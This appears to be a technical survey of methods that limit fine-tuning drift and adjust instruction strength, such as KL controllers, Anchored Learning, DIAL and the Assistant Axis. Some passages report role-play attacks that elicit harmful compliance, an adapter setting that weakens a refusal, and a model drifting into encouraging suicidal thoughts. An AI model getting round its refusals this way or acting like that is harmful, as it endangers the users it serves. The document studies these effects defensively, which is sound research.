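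GPRL uses a preference model that compares replies along three learned dimensions instead of giving each reply a single score. The dimensions correspond roughly to helpfulness against verbosity, accuracy against fluency, and safety against directness. For each prompt, the policy writes eight replies, and the preference model compares each one with the other seven. Before adding up the scores, GPRL rescales them to give each dimension the same spread, so that no dimension dominates merely because its raw scores are larger.

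The monitor uses the scores before this rescaling. Let $s_l(t)$ be dimension $l$'s share of the total variance among the replies at step $t$. The monitor compares the current shares with those at the start of training:

$$D(t) = \sum_l s_l(t)\,\ln\frac{s_l(t)}{s_l(0)}$$

Umer and colleagues call $D$ drift, but it measures change in the pattern of the reward scores, not the policy's distance from the reference model. Suppose each dimension starts with a third of the variance. If one dimension's share grows to 80% and the others shrink to 10% each, $D$ is 0.46. The controller acts when $D$ exceeds 0.2, which in this example happens when one dimension's share reaches about 65%.

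It then makes two changes at every step until $D$ is back below the threshold:

1. It multiplies each dimension's weight by $\sqrt{s_l(0)/s_l(t)}$ and rescales the weights so that they average 1. With shares of 80%, 10% and 10%, the first step lowers the dominant dimension's weight from 1 to 0.45 and raises the other two to 1.27.
2. It raises β by half, up to a ceiling of 0.2. From the starting value of 0.01, β reaches the ceiling in eight steps.

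Once $D$ falls below the threshold, β declines by only 1% per step, so a full return to 0.01 takes about 300 steps. This controller tightens much faster than that of Ziegler and colleagues, but only once the imbalance is large.

Umer and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for five epochs (passes through the data) with and without the controller, using preference models of two sizes. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for the judge's preference for long replies.

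| Preference model | Controller | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 | Epoch 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | Off | 45.39 | 48.62 | 47.13 | 43.85 | 39.27 |
| 2B | On | 45.62 | 48.93 | 51.08 | 50.81 | 50.18 |
| 8B | Off | 49.74 | 55.92 | 52.84 | 51.46 | 47.82 |
| 8B | On | 49.83 | 53.96 | 56.51 | 56.84 | 56.47 |

By the fifth epoch, the controller raised the score by 10.91 points with the smaller preference model and 8.65 with the larger one. Much of this gap arises because the uncontrolled runs went on too long. At their best epochs, the runs with the larger model scored 55.92 without the controller and 56.84 with it, and the difference with the smaller model was 2.46 points. The controller's main benefit is therefore that a developer doesn't have to know when to stop training.

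It is also unclear how the controller produced the gain at the third epoch, and Umer and colleagues do not explain it. With the larger preference model, the uncontrolled run ended that epoch with $D$ at 0.11, well below the threshold at which the controller acts, yet the controlled run scored 3.67 points higher. $D$ may have crossed the threshold briefly during training, or the two runs may have differed for other reasons. Even a threshold of 0.4 gave a score 2.78 points above the uncontrolled run's.

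With a very sensitive monitor (threshold 0.05), the score at the third epoch was 52.44, slightly below the 52.84 without a controller. Umer and colleagues attribute this to legitimate learning, which can also concentrate the variance in one dimension, for example when the prompts mostly call for accuracy. The monitor can't distinguish such learning from exploitation of the reward. They do not prove that the loop settles, and they note that bad settings could make it oscillate.

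### Does a high β hold a model in place?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) also has a coefficient β, but it works differently there. Let $M$ be the margin, which measures how much more the training has raised the log-probability of the better reply than that of the worse one, relative to the reference model. DPO minimises

$$-\ln \sigma(\beta M), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Researchers usually expect a high $\beta$ to keep the model close to the reference. If people prefer the first of two replies 90% of the time, the loss is lowest when the margin $M$ satisfies $\beta M = \ln 9 \approx 2.2$. This margin is 22 nats at $\beta = 0.1$ and 2.2 nats at $\beta = 1$.

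In *Adaptive KL Control for Direct Preference Optimization in Instruction-Following LLMs*, Chai (2026) claims the opposite, that a high β amplifies the updates and causes excessive drift. The argument is based on the size of the gradient, which is proportional to $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta M)$, where $M$ is the margin. At the start of training the margin is zero and this factor is $\beta/2$, so a tenfold increase in β makes the first gradient ten times as large.

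Both claims are correct, but they apply to different stages of training.

| Margin M | Push at β = 0.1 | Push at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.043 | 0.047 |
| 10 | 0.027 | 0.00005 |

With the higher β, the model moves faster at first and stops much sooner. Chai's claim therefore matters most for very short runs. Even in those runs, many common optimisers rescale each step by the typical size of recent gradients, which cancels much of the difference in the first row.

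Chai's method, DualLoop-DPO, adjusts β with two loops. The fast loop multiplies β by $1 + 4H$, where $H$ measures the model's uncertainty on the current batch, so an uncertainty of 0.5 triples β. This is meant to make the model learn more from pairs on which it is uncertain. The slow loop tracks a smoothed average of the KL divergence and raises β when it exceeds a target. If the divergence stays at twice the target, β grows by 1% per step.

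The slow loop raises β in response to drift, which makes sense only if a higher β reduces drift, as is usually assumed. If a higher β increased drift, each increase would cause more drift and trigger another increase. The design thus conflicts with the argument for it, although the loop could still work if β restrains drift more than it increases it at that stage.

The experiments can't show whether DualLoop-DPO limits drift, because Chai reports how often judge models preferred the replies, not how far the models moved. The training used about 300 preference pairs, 120 steps and one random seed. The judges preferred DualLoop-DPO to DPO with a fixed β in 86.3% of comparisons. Removing the smoothing from the slow loop lowered the win rate from 86% to 78%, as one would expect if noise in the KL estimate matters.

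DualLoop-DPO also beat the method from *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), which chooses β separately for each example. However, one judge preferred DualLoop-DPO in 91.0% of these comparisons and the other in only 63.9%. On prompts that test safety, the judges preferred the original model to DualLoop-DPO about 70% of the time. The two loops did not prevent this loss, since neither measures safety.

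### A target that moves with the model

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually has no mechanism for controlling drift. Each training example pulls the model towards a fixed reply, however far that reply is from what the model would write. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control*, proposed Anchored Learning, which replaces this distant target with a series of nearer ones.

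1. Train a copy of the original model with ordinary SFT and freeze it.
2. Return to the original model. For each position in the training replies, mix its probabilities for the next token with those of the frozen SFT copy. The mixture is the anchor.
3. Train the model to match the anchor for a few epochs.
4. Build a new anchor from the updated model and the same frozen copy, and repeat.

If $p_t$ is the current model, $p_{\mathrm{SFT}}$ the frozen copy and $\mu$ the share of the copy in the mixture, the anchor is

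$$q_t = (1-\mu)\,p_t + \mu\,p_{\mathrm{SFT}}$$

and its distance from the current model has an upper limit:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_t \,\|\, p_t) \le \mu\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\mathrm{SFT}} \,\|\, p_t)$$

Suppose the current model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the SFT copy gives them 0.5 each. The full distance is 0.511 nats. With $\mu = 0.5$, the anchor gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. It is 0.154 nats from the current model, which is within the limit of 0.255. In most of their experiments, Wang, Sun and colleagues mixed the logarithms of the probabilities instead, and they prove a similar limit for that method.

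Anchored Learning limits how far the model moves in each round, but not how far it moves in total. If the model matched every anchor exactly, it would cover half of the remaining distance to the SFT copy each round, and after the five rounds used in the experiments it would be 97% of the way there. The researchers prove that the process converges to the SFT copy, so in theory the model ends up forgetting as much as that copy has.

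In practice the two models differed greatly. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on three tasks: iGSM (synthetic school mathematics), MedCalc (medical calculations) and IFEval. The first number is the score on the trained task, and the second is the average, calculated from the reported scores, over six general tests of knowledge, arithmetic and programming.

| Training | iGSM | MedCalc | IFEval |
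|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.4 / 57.1 | 13.3 / 57.1 | 39.8 / 57.1 |
| Ordinary SFT | 100.0 / 1.7 | 57.4 / 2.6 | 69.4 / 51.6 |
| SFT with a tenth of the learning rate | 93.0 / 49.6 | 54.4 / 47.8 | 44.9 / 55.4 |
| SFT with a fixed KL penalty | 60.6 / 11.9 | 35.6 / 9.2 | 50.4 / 52.2 |
| SFT on regenerated replies of the model's own | 29.4 / 56.8 | 29.0 / 51.5 | 52.6 / 54.0 |
| Anchored Learning | 93.6 / 53.3 | 56.3 / 51.1 | 65.2 / 54.2 |

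On iGSM and MedCalc, ordinary SFT destroyed almost all of the general abilities, while Anchored Learning kept most of them and learned nearly as much. The researchers report that Anchored Learning lost under 5% on these two tasks, but their detailed results imply losses of 3.8 and 6.0 points. Lowering the learning rate alone achieved much of the same benefit. Anchored Learning preserved 3.7 points more than this on iGSM and 3.3 more on MedCalc.

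Anchored Learning's advantage over the lower learning rate was different on IFEval, the only one of the three tasks that concerns instruction following. The lower rate gained just 5.1 points there, while Anchored Learning gained 25.4. Ordinary SFT gained 29.6 points and lost only 5.5 on the general tests, so there was less damage to prevent. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Anchored Learning gained 24.4 points on IFEval and lost 0.2 on the general tests, while ordinary SFT gained 30.0 and lost 6.3. None of the six general tests measures whether replies became emptier, which was the main damage in the experiments of Yoon and colleagues.

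The theory predicts convergence to the SFT copy, so it can't explain these results. One likely reason for the discrepancy is that the model matches each anchor only approximately and only on the training data, so it may stay closer to its original behaviour on other prompts. The anchor also gives some probability to tokens the model already prefers, which probably weakens the large corrections on unlikely tokens that Lin and colleagues linked to forgetting.

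Small steps can still add up to a large drop in performance. When the researchers used the method to train the Qwen model on iGSM, MedCalc and IFEval in turn, its iGSM score fell from 93.6 after the first stage to 70.0 after the third, and its MedCalc score fell from 51.2 to 29.7 during the last stage alone. SFT with the low learning rate did worse, ending at 33.0 on iGSM and 15.7 on MedCalc. Training with the method also takes about 1.5 to 2 times as long as ordinary SFT.

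### Supplying a trait so that the weights need not learn it

All of these methods control how far or how fast training changes a model. In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) instead tried to stop training from changing particular traits, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

Their method works on activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. They had a model answer the same questions under two system prompts, one encouraging the trait and one discouraging it. They averaged the activations over each set of replies and subtracted the second average from the first. The result, a persona vector, is a direction in the activations that corresponds to the trait. Adding the vector while the model writes strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait.

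A developer could therefore subtract the vector after a model has picked up an unwanted trait. Preventative steering instead adds the vector during training, so that the model already shows the trait while it learns from the data, and stops adding it when training ends.

A model with a single weight $w$ shows why steering during training can help. Suppose that the strength of the trait is $w + c$, where $c$ is the amount that steering adds, and that the trait has a strength of 1 in the training data. Without steering, training raises $w$ from 0 to 1, so the model acquires the trait. With $c = 1$, the output matches the data from the start, so training has no error to correct and $w$ stays at 0. When the developer removes the steering, the trait is gone. Steering that is too weak or too strong still lets training change the weight. If $c$ is 0.6, $w$ rises to 0.4, and if $c$ is 1.5, $w$ falls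 to −0.5.

This method counteracts an expected change rather than responding to a measured one, so the developer must know in advance which trait the data will teach and roughly how strongly.

Chen, Arditi and colleagues tested preventative steering on Qwen and Llama models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, with data that made the models more malicious, more sycophantic or more likely to invent facts. It greatly reduced the rise in these traits, with little loss on MMLU. Subtracting the vector after training also reduced the traits, but strong subtraction lowered MMLU scores more. These results favour steering during training, but MMLU is a multiple-choice test and would not detect many other side effects, such as changes in the length or tone of replies.

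### Drift that no sensor measures

Each of these methods leaves some kinds of drift uncorrected, because it measures or plans for only part of a model's behaviour.

| Method | What it measures during training | What it changes | Drift it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive KL control and DualLoop-DPO | Distance from the reference model | β | A rare but harmful change |
| PID multiplier | A cost that the developer has defined | The weight on that cost | Damage that the cost omits |
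| GPRL | The balance between reward dimensions | Their weights and β | A flaw that all the dimensions share |
| Anchored Learning | Nothing | The training target | Losses on prompts outside the training data |
| Preventative steering | Nothing | The activations | Traits without a vector |

The first gap can be very large. In the earlier example, a dangerous reply became a hundred times more likely but added only 0.036 nats to the KL divergence. That is less than half a percent of the movement permitted by a controller with a target of 8 nats.

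Ziegler and colleagues trained summarisation models with a KL penalty, but the models still learned an unplanned behaviour, copying whole sentences from the articles. The people rating the summaries had been told to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and copying is an easy way to be accurate. A KL penalty limits how much a model can change overall, but the reward still determines which changes it makes within that limit.

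GPRL can detect a shift towards one quality but not a shift that affects all three dimensions alike. If the preference model favours long replies on every dimension, the policy's replies can keep getting longer while the shares of variance stay the same and $D$ stays at zero. Umer and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't recover a quality that the preference model doesn't represent.

A developer could also test important abilities during training and feed the results to the controller. These tests are slower and take more compute than a KL estimate, which needs only replies and probabilities that training already produces. Because the test results would arrive late, the controller would have to make smaller corrections.

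## Methods that set instruction strength after training

Fine-tuning sets one balance between responsiveness and stability for all users. Yet when two people ask for a short answer, one may want a sentence and the other a paragraph. Some researchers therefore argue that people should be able to set instruction strength when they use the model, without changing its weights. Such a setting can't cause drift across training, because switching it off restores the original model. Partial adaptation also needs no further training, but it changes the weights and affects all instructions at once.

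Models respond weakly when a user states in words how strongly to follow an instruction. In one test in *DIAL* (2026), Gemma-2-9B had to work a concept, such as Shakespeare, into its answers. Changing the wording from "very slightly" to "extremely" raised the concept's score by only about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 2. Numerical levels in the prompt did no better.

### Guidance with and without the instruction

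Classifier-free guidance offers finer control. Researchers first used it in image generators, to set how closely a picture follows its description, and Li and colleagues later used a version of it to keep a chatbot to its system prompt. At each step, the model computes two distributions for the next token, $\pi_{\mathrm{base}}$ from the request alone and $\pi_{\mathrm{prompted}}$ from the request with the instruction. It then samples from a combination of the two:

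$$\pi_\alpha(y_t) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y_t)^{1-\alpha}\;\pi_{\mathrm{prompted}}(y_t)^{\alpha}$$

The adherence level α sets the strength of the instruction. At α = 0 the instruction has no effect, and at α = 1 it has the same effect as in ordinary prompting. Values between 0 and 1 weaken that effect, and values above 1 strengthen it.

Suppose there are only two tokens, and the first has a probability of 0.2 without the instruction and 0.6 with it. At α = 2, the first token's weight is 0.6² / 0.2 = 1.8, and the second's is 0.4² / 0.8 = 0.2. Dividing the first weight by the total of 2 gives the first token a probability of 0.9.

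| α | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the first token | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

The formula multiplies each token's ordinary probability by the ratio $\pi_{\mathrm{prompted}}/\pi_{\mathrm{base}}$, raised to the power α. By Bayes' rule, this ratio measures how strongly the token indicates that the instruction was present. A high α therefore gives compliance more weight relative to answering the request naturally. Yoon and colleagues found a similar imbalance in training that rewarded only compliance with constraints.

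High values of α can also make strange tokens likely. A token might have a probability of one in 10,000 without the instruction and one in 100 with it. At α = 2, its weight is 0.01² / 0.0001, or 1, while all the other tokens together have a weight of about 0.98, so the model would choose this token about half the time.

### Building the setting into an adapter

Guidance is slow because the model has to run twice for every token. DIAL avoids the second run with an adapter, a small added network that learns to imitate guidance at many levels. For Gemma-2-9B it has 20.6 million parameters, about 0.2% of the size of the model, whose own weights stay frozen. Training repeats four steps:

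1. Pick a request, an instruction and a random α between 0.5 and 2.
2. Let the model write a reply with the adapter switched on. The model sees only the request, while the adapter receives the instruction and α.
3. At every token of the reply, run the frozen model with and without the instruction and combine the results by the guidance formula.
4. Adjust the adapter so that its distribution for the next token moves closer to the guided one.

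The training data are on-policy, and nobody has to write or label any replies. The adapter itself works at one layer near the middle of the model. From the instruction and the recent text, it computes a direction $u$ and a threshold τ, which also depends on α. If $h$ is the model's vector of activations for the current token, the edit is

$$h' = h + \max(\tau - u \cdot h,\; 0)\,u$$

followed by a learned adjustment to the vector's length. If the activations measure 3 along $u$ and the threshold is 5, the adapter adds 2. If they already measure 6, it adds nothing.

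The researchers chose the range for α by testing guidance itself on Gemma-2-9B. At α = 0.5, replies expressed the concept hardly more than they did with no instruction, so lower values would add little. As α rose from 1 to 2, fluency fell from 1.58 to 1.27 out of 2. Above 2, the loss of quality outweighed the extra adherence, and a combined score for concept, relevance and fluency fell from 1.32 to 1.23 at α = 2.5.

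The adapter reproduced the order of the levels but not their full strength.

| α | Concept, guidance | Fluency, guidance | Concept, DIAL | Fluency, DIAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.23 | 1.60 | 0.20 | 1.63 |
| 1 | 1.13 | 1.58 | 0.93 | 1.47 |
| 1.5 | 1.46 | 1.45 | 1.29 | 1.36 |
| 2 | 1.58 | 1.27 | 1.42 | 1.26 |

DIAL's text is less fluent than guidance's for the same amount of expression. DIAL needs α = 2 to reach a concept score of 1.42, with a fluency of 1.26, while guidance reaches about the same concept score at α = 1.375, with a fluency of 1.50. This is probably because the adapter edits one layer, whereas a prompt influences all of them. Strong settings mainly reduced fluency, and DIAL's replies stayed relevant, as its score for answering the original request only fell from 1.98 to 1.90.

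The advantage of DIAL's adapter over guidance is speed. On Gemma-2-9B, DIAL kept 96 to 99% of the ordinary model's output speed in vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. Guidance kept 86% when generating one reply at a time and 41% when generating 256 at once.

### What stronger personas cost

A second version of the adapter, trained on many kinds of instruction, also handled personas such as "humorous" and "apathetic". Three judge models scored each reply from 0 to 100 for persona strength and coherence. In the table, the persona is already in the system prompt, and the adapter strengthens it further. The first number is the average persona score and the second is coherence.

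| Model | Prompt alone | Adapter at α = 0.5 | Adapter at α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-14B | 68.5 / 91.8 | 70.2 / 91.2 | 78.2 / 80.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.6 / 90.5 | 76.5 / 89.2 | 82.7 / 80.6 |
| LFM2.5-1.2B | 76.5 / 77.1 | 77.5 / 74.6 | 90.4 / 55.1 |

A small increase in strength can make the persona stronger with little loss of coherence. At α = 0.5, Qwen gained 4.9 points of persona and lost 1.3 points of coherence, but the next 6.2 points of persona came with a further loss of 8.6 points. The smallest model, Llama-3.1-8B, lost the most coherence. It already scored 91.9 for persona with a prompt in the user's message, and the adapter at α = 2 added only 1.8 points while coherence fell from 86.4 to 58.1. Some loss seems to come with any strong persona, since a plain prompt also lowered coherence in every model.

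The same value of α has different effects in different models. With the adapter alone and α = 1, the average persona score was 75.8 for Gemma-2-9B and 38.2 for Llama-3.1-8B. A developer would therefore have to calibrate the scale for each model before offering it to users.

Increasing instruction strength did not always improve compliance with instructions that a program can check. Adding the adapter at α = 1 to an ordinary prompt raised IFEval scores for five of six models, by 2.0 to 11.7 points. At α = 2, three of the six scored lower than with the prompt alone. The adapter's training included all 25 IFEval templates, so the gains may be smaller for unfamiliar constraints.

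Without the prompt, the adapter only partly replaced an instruction. At α = 2, Gemma followed 87.9% of punctuation rules, close to the 90.9% it followed with a prompt, but it wrote in the requested language only 12.9% of the time, compared with 93.5% with a prompt.

### Turning up the system prompt

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, apply guidance to system prompts. In one example, a model told to play a six-year-old still answers that iron melts at 1,538 degrees Celsius. They attribute this to training that makes the model a knowledgeable assistant by default. Their method contrasts the custom system prompt with a default one, such as "You are a helpful assistant", and exaggerates the difference. It needs no training but roughly doubles the computation.

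They tested five open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. Their scale starts at 0 for ordinary prompting, so the table adds 1 to their values to match the α used above. The five-model averages come from their detailed results.

| Test | α = 1 (ordinary prompting) | α = 2 | α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, strict accuracy | 70.0 | 73.0 | 67.5 |
| Mathematics accuracy when playing a weak student | 67.1 | 29.6 | 17.1 |
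| Mathematics accuracy when playing a strong student | 90.2 | 87.9 | 77.7 |
| Specialist assistant: relevant questions accepted | 82.4 | 67.7 | 55.6 |
| Specialist assistant: off-topic questions refused | 43.7 | 64.0 | 76.3 |

The best α differed by task, which supports making it adjustable. Compliance with format constraints, which fit the model's usual behaviour, peaked at about α = 2. The average gain there was 3.1 points, less than the 5.2 given in the paper's text. The effect of telling the model to play a weak student, which conflicts with its training, kept growing up to α = 3.

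A model playing a weak student may get sums wrong because it plays the role well or because it is damaged, so the strong student serves as a control. Between α = 1 and α = 2, the weak student's accuracy fell by 37.5 points and the strong student's by only 2.3, so most of the change came from the role. Between α = 2 and α = 3, the falls were 12.5 and 10.2 points, so much of the later drop may be general damage.

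The specialist assistants had to answer questions in one field, such as medicine, and refuse the rest. At higher settings they refused more off-topic questions but also more relevant ones. Guidance amplifies every difference between the two prompts, probably including a greater readiness to refuse any question.

Dong and colleagues made the contrast more precise by replacing the default prompt with one describing an assistant that answers every question regardless of its role. At α = 4, this raised Llama-3.1-8B's refusals of off-topic questions from 17.9% to 62.8%, while its acceptance of relevant questions fell only from 98.9% to 96.2%. However, Llama still refused under 5% of off-topic questions designed to trick it, and Qwen-2.5-7B refused fewer off-topic questions than with the default prompt.

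Guidance also made accuracy less sensitive to the prompt's exact wording. Across five versions of the IFEval system prompt, one model's accuracy ranged from 56.8 to 63.8 with ordinary prompting, and from 65.0 to 68.6 with guidance at α = 2.

### Activation steering as proportional control

Activation steering changes a model's activations while it generates text, usually by adding a direction found in the same way as a persona vector. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025) showed in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* that this amounts to proportional control, with the model's layers in place of time steps.

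At each layer, the set-point is the average activation for the desired kind of text, and the error $e_k$ is its difference from the average for the undesired kind. Ordinary steering adds a correction $u_k$ proportional to this error. Reduced to a single number, the error in the next layer is

$$e_{k+1} = a\,(e_k - u_k) + w$$

where $a$ describes how the layer stretches or shrinks a difference and $w$ is a disturbance that the layer adds. Take $a = 1$, $w = 1$ and an initial error of 10. With a gain of 0.5, the error goes through 6, 4, 3 and 2.5 and settles at 2. It stays there because a correction of 1 is just enough to cancel each layer's disturbance. A higher gain makes the remaining error smaller, but brings a risk of oscillation.

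The researchers' method, PID Steering, adds the integral and derivative terms of PID control. The integral term, here a sum over earlier layers, grows until it cancels a constant disturbance. In the example, an integral gain of 0.1 brings the error to zero after an overshoot to −1.6. The derivative term is meant to reduce such overshoots.

Nguyen and colleagues saw this pattern in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and in a 150-layer model with random weights. Proportional steering left a lasting error, the integral term removed it but overshot, and the derivative term reduced the overshoot. The derivative term doesn't help at every setting; in the example above, adding a derivative gain of 0.2 slightly increases the overshoot, to −1.7.

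They then used steering to reduce toxic language. The table compares PID Steering with a version of proportional steering that also works layer by layer, computing each correction after applying the earlier ones. Toxicity is the percentage of toxic replies according to a classifier and two judge models, averaged over ten runs.

| Model | Steering | Classifier | Llama judge | QVQ judge | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
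| Gemma-2-2B | None | 4.17 | 13.42 | 14.17 | 53.1 |
| | Proportional | 0.68 ± 0.21 | 3.23 ± 0.44 | 3.70 ± 0.14 | 51.8 |
| | PID | 0.51 ± 0.21 | 2.90 ± 0.55 | 3.40 ± 0.04 | 51.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | None | 5.80 | 15.00 | 15.81 | 65.3 |
| | Proportional | 1.21 ± 0.41 | 5.09 ± 0.64 | 5.73 ± 0.05 | 64.2 |
| | PID | 0.72 ± 0.49 | 4.36 ± 0.81 | 4.90 ± 0.14 | 64.5 |

Proportional steering achieved most of the reduction. PID consistently reduced it further, but on the first two measures the extra gain was about the size of the variation between runs. Both methods lowered MMLU scores by one or two points.

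PID Steering uses control theory to design its correction, but applies that correction without feedback when the model is in use (open-loop control). It computes its vectors from errors averaged over training prompts and applies the same vectors to every reply. If a conversation pushes the activations somewhere unusual, the method doesn't measure the change or correct for it.

### The Assistant Axis

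*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) introduces a correction that responds to the current reply. It was designed to hold a model to its default manner during a conversation, not to strengthen an instruction.

To find a direction for that manner, the researchers had three models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) play 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts. Each character had five system prompts and answered the same 240 questions. A judge model removed the replies that didn't show the character, and the researchers averaged the activations over the rest. The Assistant Axis is the average activation for the model's ordinary replies minus the average over all the fully played characters.

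They had good reason to single out this direction. The main way in which the characters' activations differed was nearly the same in all three models, with evaluators and consultants at one end and bards and ghosts at the other. The ordinary assistant lay close to the evaluators and consultants, but it was not extreme in any of the next nine directions they examined.

The direction seems to come partly from pretraining. Two pretrained models that had never been trained as assistants more often described themselves as therapists or consultants when the researchers pushed them along it.

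Lu and colleagues then had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The three models stayed near the assistant end during help with coding and writing. They moved away from it when the simulated user discussed emotional problems, questioned the model about its own awareness, or asked it to write in a particular voice.

The latest user message accounted for 53 to 77% of the variation in the position of the next reply, but it hardly predicted the change in position from the previous reply. This suggests that the model responds mostly to what the user has just written, rather than drifting further with every turn. Drift also didn't accumulate in Ding and colleagues' much longer coding sessions.

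Movement away from the assistant end of the axis can make harmful replies more likely. In a further test, a model first played one of the characters and then received a harmful request. It complied more often when its first reply lay further from the assistant end, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52, and very rarely when that reply lay near it. Models playing demons complied more often than models playing angels, although the two lay at similar distances, so the axis does not measure harm itself.

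### Holding activations above a floor

To prevent this movement, Lu and colleagues use a method they call activation capping, which, despite its name, sets a minimum for activations along the axis. The formula is the same as for DIAL's edit, except that the direction is always the Assistant Axis and the threshold is a constant. Activations above the threshold stay unchanged, and those below it are raised to it. The best threshold was close to the average for ordinary assistant replies. The researchers applied the method at eight of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

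Without the floor, prompts that ask a model to play a character who would agree to a harmful request succeeded 65 to 89% of the time, depending on the model. The floor reduced harmful replies to these prompts by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. At those success rates, roughly a quarter to a third of the attacks would still succeed after a 60% reduction.

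The result is probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the layers and the threshold using the same tests that produced it. They also added up the changes on the four tests of ability, so a gain on one could hide a loss on another. In one of the individual conversations they examined, Llama gradually stopped behaving like an assistant while talking to a simulated user in distress and ended up encouraging suicidal thoughts. With the floor in place, this happened much less.

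### A dial for instructions and a floor for the default

DIAL and activation capping make nearly the same edit for opposite purposes. DIAL takes its direction from the instruction, so a higher setting makes the model more responsive. Activation capping takes its direction from the model's default behaviour, so it makes the model more stable whatever the user asks. Both act on every token, which may help in long conversations, where the system prompt's influence can weaken as text accumulates.

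The two can conflict. Suppose ordinary replies measure 10 along the Assistant Axis, the floor is also 10, and an instruction to play a character lowers the measurement to 7 at α = 1 and to 4 at α = 2. The floor raises both measurements back to 10. Increasing α could still change the reply in other ways, but it could not make the reply less like an assistant's.

Dong and colleagues treat the assistant persona as an obstacle that keeps a model from playing a child or a struggling student, while Lu and colleagues treat it as a safeguard. Which view fits depends on the instruction. A format constraint rarely requires a model to stop being an assistant, so a floor should do little harm there. Role-play and fiction in an unusual voice often do require this. The four tests used to judge the floor included neither, so it could harm responses to legitimate requests of this kind more than the scores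 suggest.

A dial without a floor carries its own risk, because a user who controls it may be able to weaken a refusal that an ordinary prompt could not. When a prompt asked Phi-4-14B for an evil persona, the model refused and scored zero for that persona. It scored 24.4 when only DIAL's adapter supplied the persona, at α = 2. A developer could let users set α but keep control of the floor, then test how much of the requested behaviour remains.

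## Does distance from the starting model predict drift?

Many methods for limiting drift during training keep the model close to its starting point. If distance from that point predicts how much a model forgets, a developer can set a maximum distance and stop training when the model reaches it. If it doesn't, KL penalties and the controllers that adjust them limit the wrong quantity, and a model could lose important abilities while staying within the maximum distance.

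Researchers measure distance from the starting model in three ways: how far the weights have moved, how much the replies to the new task's prompts have changed, and how much the replies to other prompts have changed. Critics and defenders of the idea that distance predicts drift disagree partly because they use different measures.

### The forgetting law in RL's Razor

The best evidence for a link comes from Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*. They looked for a measure that needs only the new task, because a language model has too many old tasks for anyone to check them all. They chose the KL divergence from the original model $\pi_0$, averaged over the new task's prompts:

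$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{new task}}\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

This is the divergence used in the proposed law that Lambert reports.

Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or using software tools, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can in a simulator. On each task they compared SFT with reinforcement learning that rewarded only success and had no KL penalty. They trained dozens of models with different settings, then tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks, including MMLU, IFEval and a programming test. They tested the robot model on opening and closing drawers.

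The models learned the new tasks with RL while their scores on the old ones hardly changed. When trained with SFT, they reached similar accuracy only by losing old skills, and the loss was steepest in mathematics. Larger models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, showed the same trade-off when the SFT runs on chemistry were repeated.

Finding out what determines how much a model forgets required far more training runs than were practical with language models, so the researchers built a toy task called ParityMNIST. A small network sees a handwritten digit and must name any digit of the same parity. For a picture of a 4, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct. The network first learned this task together with recognising items of clothing. The researchers then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothing. Including checkpoints saved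 during training, they had about 500 results for each training method.

When forgetting was plotted against KL divergence, the results for RL and SFT fell on a single curve. In the toy network, a quadratic curve accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96, the figure often quoted). In the language models, it accounted for 71%.

Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the weaker fit to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy, and point out that the errors around the curve average zero. But this is true of any least-squares curve with a constant term, so it doesn't rule out another cause of forgetting. Other researchers already build on the law. For example, *Denser ≠ Better* (2026), which studies models that learn from a version of themselves, assumes it to derive that a mismatched teacher causes extra forgetting.

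### Separating distance from the training method

RL and SFT differ in many ways, so the shared curve alone doesn't show that distance is what matters. The toy task allowed a better test because it has many perfect solutions at different distances from the original network.

Suppose the original network, shown an even digit, gives the answer 0 in 40% of cases, 4 and 8 in 20% each, and odd answers in the remaining 20%. Two trained networks both give a correct (even) answer in 99% of cases. The first keeps the original proportions among the correct answers, and its distance from the original is 0.43 nats. The second answers 0 in 98% of cases and 4 and 8 in 0.5% each, and its distance is 1.72 nats, four times as large despite the same accuracy.

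Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the perfect solution nearest to the starting model for each picture, then used SFT to train the network on answers drawn from it. This network forgot less than the one trained with RL. They also used SFT on answers from a network that had already been through RL, and the new network matched RL's balance of learning and forgetting. Finally, they tried two arbitrary labellings, one of which was to call every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. The two gave different trade-offs between accuracy and forgetting, but the same curve of forgetting against KL.

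These tests are the strongest evidence because the researchers changed the distance while keeping the training method the same. They are good evidence that, in the toy network, RL forgets less because it ends up closer to the starting model. Nobody can calculate the nearest perfect solution for a real language task, so the evidence for language models is still correlational.

### Why on-policy training stays close

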